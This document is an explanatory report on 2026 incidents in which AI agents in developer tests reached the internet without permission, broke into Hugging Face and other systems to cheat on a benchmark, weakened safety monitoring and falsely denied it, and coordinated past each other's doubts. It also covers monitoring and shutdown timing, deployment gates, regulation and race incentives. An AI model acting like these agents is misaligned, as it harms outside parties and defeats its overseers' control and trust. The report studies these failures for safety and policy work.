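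OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never planned to release. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who later ran the security response didn't know how significant this was |
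| July 5 | After agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials and limited private data |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI led staff to start stopping the tests |
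| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement, having notified Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying the services' owners. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

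The agents did all this to cheat on a test, ExploitGym, but the break-in didn't improve their scores. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, compared with about 22% if they had discussed tasks at random. Agents that couldn't find a legitimate answer tried riskier methods instead of giving up. Some recognised that attacking an outside company was unauthorised and refused to take part. Others had the same doubts but carried on once another agent told them to.

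The number of users turned out to be a poor measure of the danger. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. A handful of researchers can start that many agents, which few customers could afford to do.

OpenAI also did not closely monitor these tests, although it already monitored many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. In this respect, the version customers used was much safer than the one inside the company.

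Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated with two people from METR, another nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. Redwood Research states that the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned repairs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those the report notes.

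METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned of this kind of danger eighteen months earlier. It argued that agents could sabotage research or steal their own weights while only the developer was using them, and that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training. It also objected that a company developing models in secret exposes the public to risks it doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to. The same objection applies to OpenAI's test, since Hugging Face's staff hadn't agreed to take part.

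### The pause and the new monitoring

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let workloads resume one by one. On August 18, it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety before. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

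In the monitoring that OpenAI announced that day, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

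Under this rule, staff who are unsure have to stop the run. In May they needed a reason to act, and nobody senior enough had one.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company requires monitoring for training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools.

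OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the incident is an easy test for the monitors because OpenAI had used it to improve their ability to spot this behaviour. The next failure may look different, and Astra's reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessor's did.

#### How much a fast shutdown helps

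In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. But the decision usually takes much longer than the shutdown. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly 290 an hour. At that pace, the agents could carry out the following number of actions during each delay.

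| Delay | Actions in that time |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds, after a decision to stop | 3 |
| 1 hour, if the alert and the staff each take 30 minutes | 290 |
| About 2¾ hours, as in an incident on September 20 | 800 |
| 8 days, from the break-in to OpenAI's alert | The whole attack |

An incident in September tested OpenAI's new safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added further barriers.

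That is a large improvement on July. It also shows that the new security barriers had failed within weeks, and that a run can continue for two and a half hours after a person sees a problem.

### Other cases, and who heard about them

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by October 16, most of them from May or June. A few days later, OpenAI described two newer cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

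The Australian government waited longest of those whose cases became well known. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His distinction is fair because, even if the damage turns out to be small, a government that doesn't know about a breach can't check for stolen data or repair the portal.

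Other developers have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Meta had also reported agents escaping from test environments. The problem also occurs when an outside body runs the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its cybersecurity tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5.

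*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku was one of Anthropic's small models and already on public sale, so internal use can be dangerous even with an ordinary model if the test environment is connected to the live internet.

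### Gates before internal use

For most of the industry's history, a developer's staff could start using a new model as soon as it worked. OpenAI now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes this process.

| Stage | Who or what uses the model | Main protections |
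|---|---|---|
| Research | Training runs, tests and researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff doing ordinary work | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

In the research stage, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection because it doesn't yet trust their behaviour to prevent harm. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than customers use. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. It therefore has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that it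 can find weak points first.

Internal deployment removes much of this isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security limits. Others replay past work by OpenAI's coding agents to see what the new model would do. OpenAI applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public. Staff who use the coding agent must normally use a reviewer program that sends risky actions back to them, and OpenAI monitors everything the model does.

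These requirements are sensible, and OpenAI has plainly built them around what went wrong in the summer. But it has not published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell how badly a model would have to behave to stay in the research stage. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, with oversight from a board committee.

Anthropic has used a much shorter review period. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely, the first time the company had arranged one. The review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage internal systems. A day is enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but too short to learn much about one that misbehaves only on its third day of work on a hard problem. Apollo Research found three days too short for firm conclusions about Astra.

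#### Outside assessors

In November OpenAI began letting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records of past training and tests. OpenAI pays them nothing, but it approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

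Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will see findings only about models it can already use. Transluce will at least report which requests OpenAI turned down. Its complete findings go to the board's safety committee, which sits above the executives.

### What the law requires

California has the more explicit rules on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of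 Emergency Services summaries of their assessments, normally every three months.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the Act's definitions of such an incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether it counts depends largely on a clause about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. The Act doesn't require approval before internal use, and the developer doesn't have to publish the required detailed report on a new model until it releases that model.

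The European Union's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, and it exempts research and development before that. Companies that sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply are expected to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during the development of a model they later sell. A model for purely internal use can fall outside the rules altogether, unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the Hugging Face incident, the year's best-known accident, so the rules may cover that kind of model least.

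OpenAI published a separate document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. It relies on specific legal limits on computing, while the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't. The Preparedness Framework can therefore cover a small but dangerous model that the other document misses, but only OpenAI enforces it.

### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

By late 2026, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their best models would ever be fit for release. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training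 new ones.

There is a reasonable case for a developer keeping a model to itself. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't access, and outsiders could still benefit from products built with it, just as Anthropic's customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code without being able to ask it for an exploit. A company could also share a new drug or a mathematical proof without releasing the model that produced it. An unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can use without access to the model.

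An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of the model. The events of the summer support this. Withholding a model protects people from malicious customers, but it does much less to protect them from the model itself. If the sources are right that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors, internal use also depends on monitoring, the safeguard that is weakening fastest.

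Keeping models internal would also concentrate capability in a few firms. A company that kept its best model would presumably use it to build the next one, and its lead could grow without outsiders knowing how large it was. The company would choose which diseases, security flaws and business problems the model worked on, and its rivals and customers would have to accept the choice. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the break-in that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere need broad access. His company's business is publishing open models, but it had also just been attacked by a model that hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about.

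Amodei's proposed waiting period is almost the opposite of keeping models for internal use, because a company could sell a much stronger model before using it to improve future ones. He and the people who favour internal-only models are worried about different dangers. Keeping a model inside the company makes sense if the main danger is criminals using it, but the developer's research department is the worst place to use it first if the main danger is AI speeding up its own development faster than anyone can check it.

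A company worried about both could stop training stronger models, as some of Mills's sources want. But if it stops alone, a less careful competitor may soon have the strongest model.

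## Do companies keep their release rules when rivals move first?

A company that enforces its own release rules will sometimes have to give up money to protect other people. This gets harder once a rival is selling a similar model, because customers can switch to it and delaying release protects fewer people.

### The incentive to launch

Suppose a company gains 100 by launching a model now instead of making it safer first. The launch causes expected harm of 400, but the company bears only 10% of this, through lawsuits and lost customers. Launching therefore costs it 40 and nets it 60, so it launches, even though people as a whole are 300 worse off. It would wait only if it bore more than 25% of the harm, since 25% of 400 equals the 100 it gains by launching.

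Now suppose a rival will launch a similar model anyway, so waiting prevents only 50 of harm. Even a company that paid for all the harm it added would launch, because 100 is more than 50. The table gives the company's net gain from launching.

| Share of the harm the company bears | If the rival waits | If the rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +60 | +95 |
| 25% | 0 | +87.5 |
| 50% | −100 | +75 |
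| 100% | −300 | +50 |

A company that bears 10% of the harm launches regardless of what its rival does. One that bears half waits if it trusts its rival to wait too, but launches if it thinks the rival is more than 57% likely to launch. For a fully liable company, the threshold is 86%. Making companies pay for harm therefore doesn't help much if they expect each other to launch.

The share of the damage a company bears also depends on the kind of harm. If a browser agent empties its users' bank accounts, those users will leave and probably sue. But when a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital may never find out which model he used. Competition should therefore weaken a company's care for outsiders more than its care for customers.

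### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a mathematical model to study a similar incentive among teams racing to build a transformative AI system. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

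Suppose that *s* is the chance of avoiding disaster, that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that losing is worth nothing to them. The leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing any level below *s* − Δ. The second team will do so if that level can be above zero, since a small chance of winning safely is better than losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to Δ.

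The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ, which is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 30% with a lead of 0.7. If the teams care less about losing, the leader can be more cautious. For example, if each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.4.

These numbers aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can win back lost customers. But the model helps explain why Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous AI system only if the company has a clear lead.

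*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hurt everyone. In the model, the players deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because a company that holds back still suffers if its rival causes one.

### Rules that companies loosened

#### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

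OpenAI argues that a rival's release raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The example uses the same reasoning, with waiting preventing harm of 50 instead of 400. The conditions are sensible, and a published exception is better than a secret one. But the exception lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI's standards can fall, and OpenAI decides for itself whether an increase in risk is "meaningful".

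#### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI's updated risk framework came out shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Financial Times had reported that some testers got only days, compared with months for earlier models. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

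Automation is a reasonable defence for tests that a computer can run and grade, but it doesn't help much when an outside expert needs two weeks to learn how a model can go wrong. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, which suggests that outsiders were still getting little time more than a year later.

Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first card about three weeks later. It said it had waited because the release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but no results were public at launch.

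None of this proves that the testing was poor. OpenAI's explanation is fair if GPT-4.1 added no new dangers, though readers had to take OpenAI's word for that. Google's explanation is weaker, because calling a model experimental doesn't protect the people who use it.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the clearest case of a company loosening a rule because of its rivals. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than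 "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

A binding commitment is meant to stop a company from changing its mind when it is tempted to. Anthropic removed its promise to pause before it ever had to act on it, so nobody found out whether it would have kept it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still credits Anthropic for saying so openly, because silently breaking a promise later would have been worse.

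Anthropic still acted cautiously two months later, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release although its policy didn't require it to. A company can be careful without a binding rule, but its rivals then have less reason to count on it to do so.

#### OpenAI's preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. It described the change as streamlining before the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI said the leaders for these subjects all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

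In both accounts, OpenAI divided the work by subject, but they differ on whether a preparedness team still exists. The practical worry is that no single team can see how the risks combine. Jain's role partly addresses this, if she has the staff and authority she needs. The reorganisation is weak evidence of declining restraint, since OpenAI delayed Astra about a week later, warning that it might have reached the company's Critical threshold.

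### Delays that cost companies money

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it wrote came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). It had already paused some training in August and, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), shifted resources towards safety. Altman said this change of focus would have a cost but be worth it (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

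Neither company has published an estimate of what its delays cost, and both benefit from looking responsible. OpenAI's pauses also followed serious security failures, so continuing could have hurt the company too. If another break-in would have led to lawsuits and new regulation, OpenAI stood to bear far more than 10% of the expected harm, and pausing was partly in its own interest.

Most of these delays also lasted only weeks, and Anthropic had a lead when it withheld Mythos Preview, so they are better evidence that companies will accept short delays than that they will let a rival stay ahead. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models is a harder test, because Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to everyone in November. If Anthropic maintains the pause for many months while competitors take its customers, sceptics will have to take company restraint more seriously.

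### Shared limits

OpenAI argues that careful developers need shared rules so that they don't fall behind by being cautious. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible condition for crossing them is having a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

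#### How the limit would work

Pachocki would base the limits on perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Training lowers the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log P per token, where P is the probability the model gave the correct token. Lower values mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, an average of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and 0.70 means about 50%.

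*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A limit just above that range would stop developers before those abilities appeared, even if nobody had designed a test for them.

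#### Problems with perplexity

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes a model's average score per token. Suppose two models each give the next word a 25% chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its score is −log 0.25, or 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens, the same total averages 0.69 per token. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of training.

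A more basic problem is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI made them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

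In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), agreed that the measure is useful for research but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Like Mowshowitz, he noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's own scores in return. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover later training, but he hasn't said what they are.

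Publishing scores may also make companies less careful. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind could get ahead with a small cut in safety. The model doesn't include agreements, however, and companies can't enforce a shared limit if they don't know who has reached it.

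#### What a limit needs

If every company keeps to a limit, waiting prevents the full harm of 400 rather than only 50 of it. But the company in the example still gains 60 by breaking the agreement if it bears only 10% of the harm. It has reason to comply only if it expects a penalty of more than 60, or more than 95 if it thinks its rival will cheat too. OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. It will probably also be hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on a method, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

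### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a company is keeping a promise and tell its rivals, without revealing the company's technical secrets. This matters most to companies that would wait if they trusted their rivals to wait too. In the example, a company that bears half the harm and sees a 70% chance of its rival launching will launch too. If an audit lowers that estimate to 20%, the company will wait.

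METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early test of how much an auditor can report. METR had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

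Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions, since the race would get worse if rivals learned from an audit how to build stronger models. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which was open to more than one interpretation. This matters less for a simple question, such as whether a company has crossed an agreed limit, because the auditor can answer yes or no.

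Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, verify its safety practices and report incidents. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31. Those auditors could do similar work, but rivals will learn little from it unless the auditors publish something.

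### Liability combined with testing

Liability changes the incentive directly by making a company bear a larger share of the harm. It works less well when the company can't pay the full damages. Suppose the expected harm of 400 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster costing 40,000, and the company can pay at most 5,000. Its expected payment is then only 50, or 12.5% of the expected harm, so it still launches.

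Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem with an economic model in which an algorithm's harm is uncertain. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone produced the best outcome for society. But if testing is cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability comes close to that outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

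Tests help partly because developers may honestly disagree about the danger. A company that bears 30% of the harm will wait if it expects total harm of 400, because its share of 120 outweighs its gain from launching, but it will launch if it expects 200, because its share is only 60. Optimistic companies are therefore more likely to launch first, and a good test gives them a reason to revise their estimates before launching.

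The 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited experiment, then use the results of any experiment to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it. This achieves the best outcome in the model, whereas a tax on expected harm fails because the regulator can't observe what developers believe. For this to work in practice, the experiment would have to reveal the harm, which small trials of chatbots often don't. The regulator would also need authority over the rival, which may be in another country.

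### Published release criteria

If a company publishes which results would stop a launch, its rivals know what to expect and have less reason to rush. Vague criteria don't give them that assurance.

California's frontier AI law gives companies' release rules some legal force, because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the revenue from a major model. Companies may also revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification. A much larger penalty would make promises more reliable, but it could also lead companies to promise less. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting some of the criteria themselves.

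### The antitrust problem

An agreement between rivals to slow down may break the law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is normally a serious violation. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

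The subscribers still have to show there was an agreement. Several chief executives saying similar things in public isn't enough by itself, and companies are generally free to ask the government for regulation, even together. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that each developer could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a joint contract. But if they all adopt the same limit after discussing it together, a court may still find that they had an agreement.

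Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman has said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

An antitrust waiver could allow useful safety talks between companies that their lawyers may otherwise forbid, because a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damages. But companies could also use those talks to protect their profits or keep out new competitors.

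Altman is probably right about much of the ordinary work, such as sharing test methods and warning each other about incidents, and guidance could make companies more comfortable doing it. A joint promise not to build stronger models is riskier, and guidance from regulators wouldn't stop private customers from suing over it. Congress could protect such a promise with a narrow exemption. It could also limit model development by law, which would make an agreement unnecessary and bind American developers that had refused to join one.
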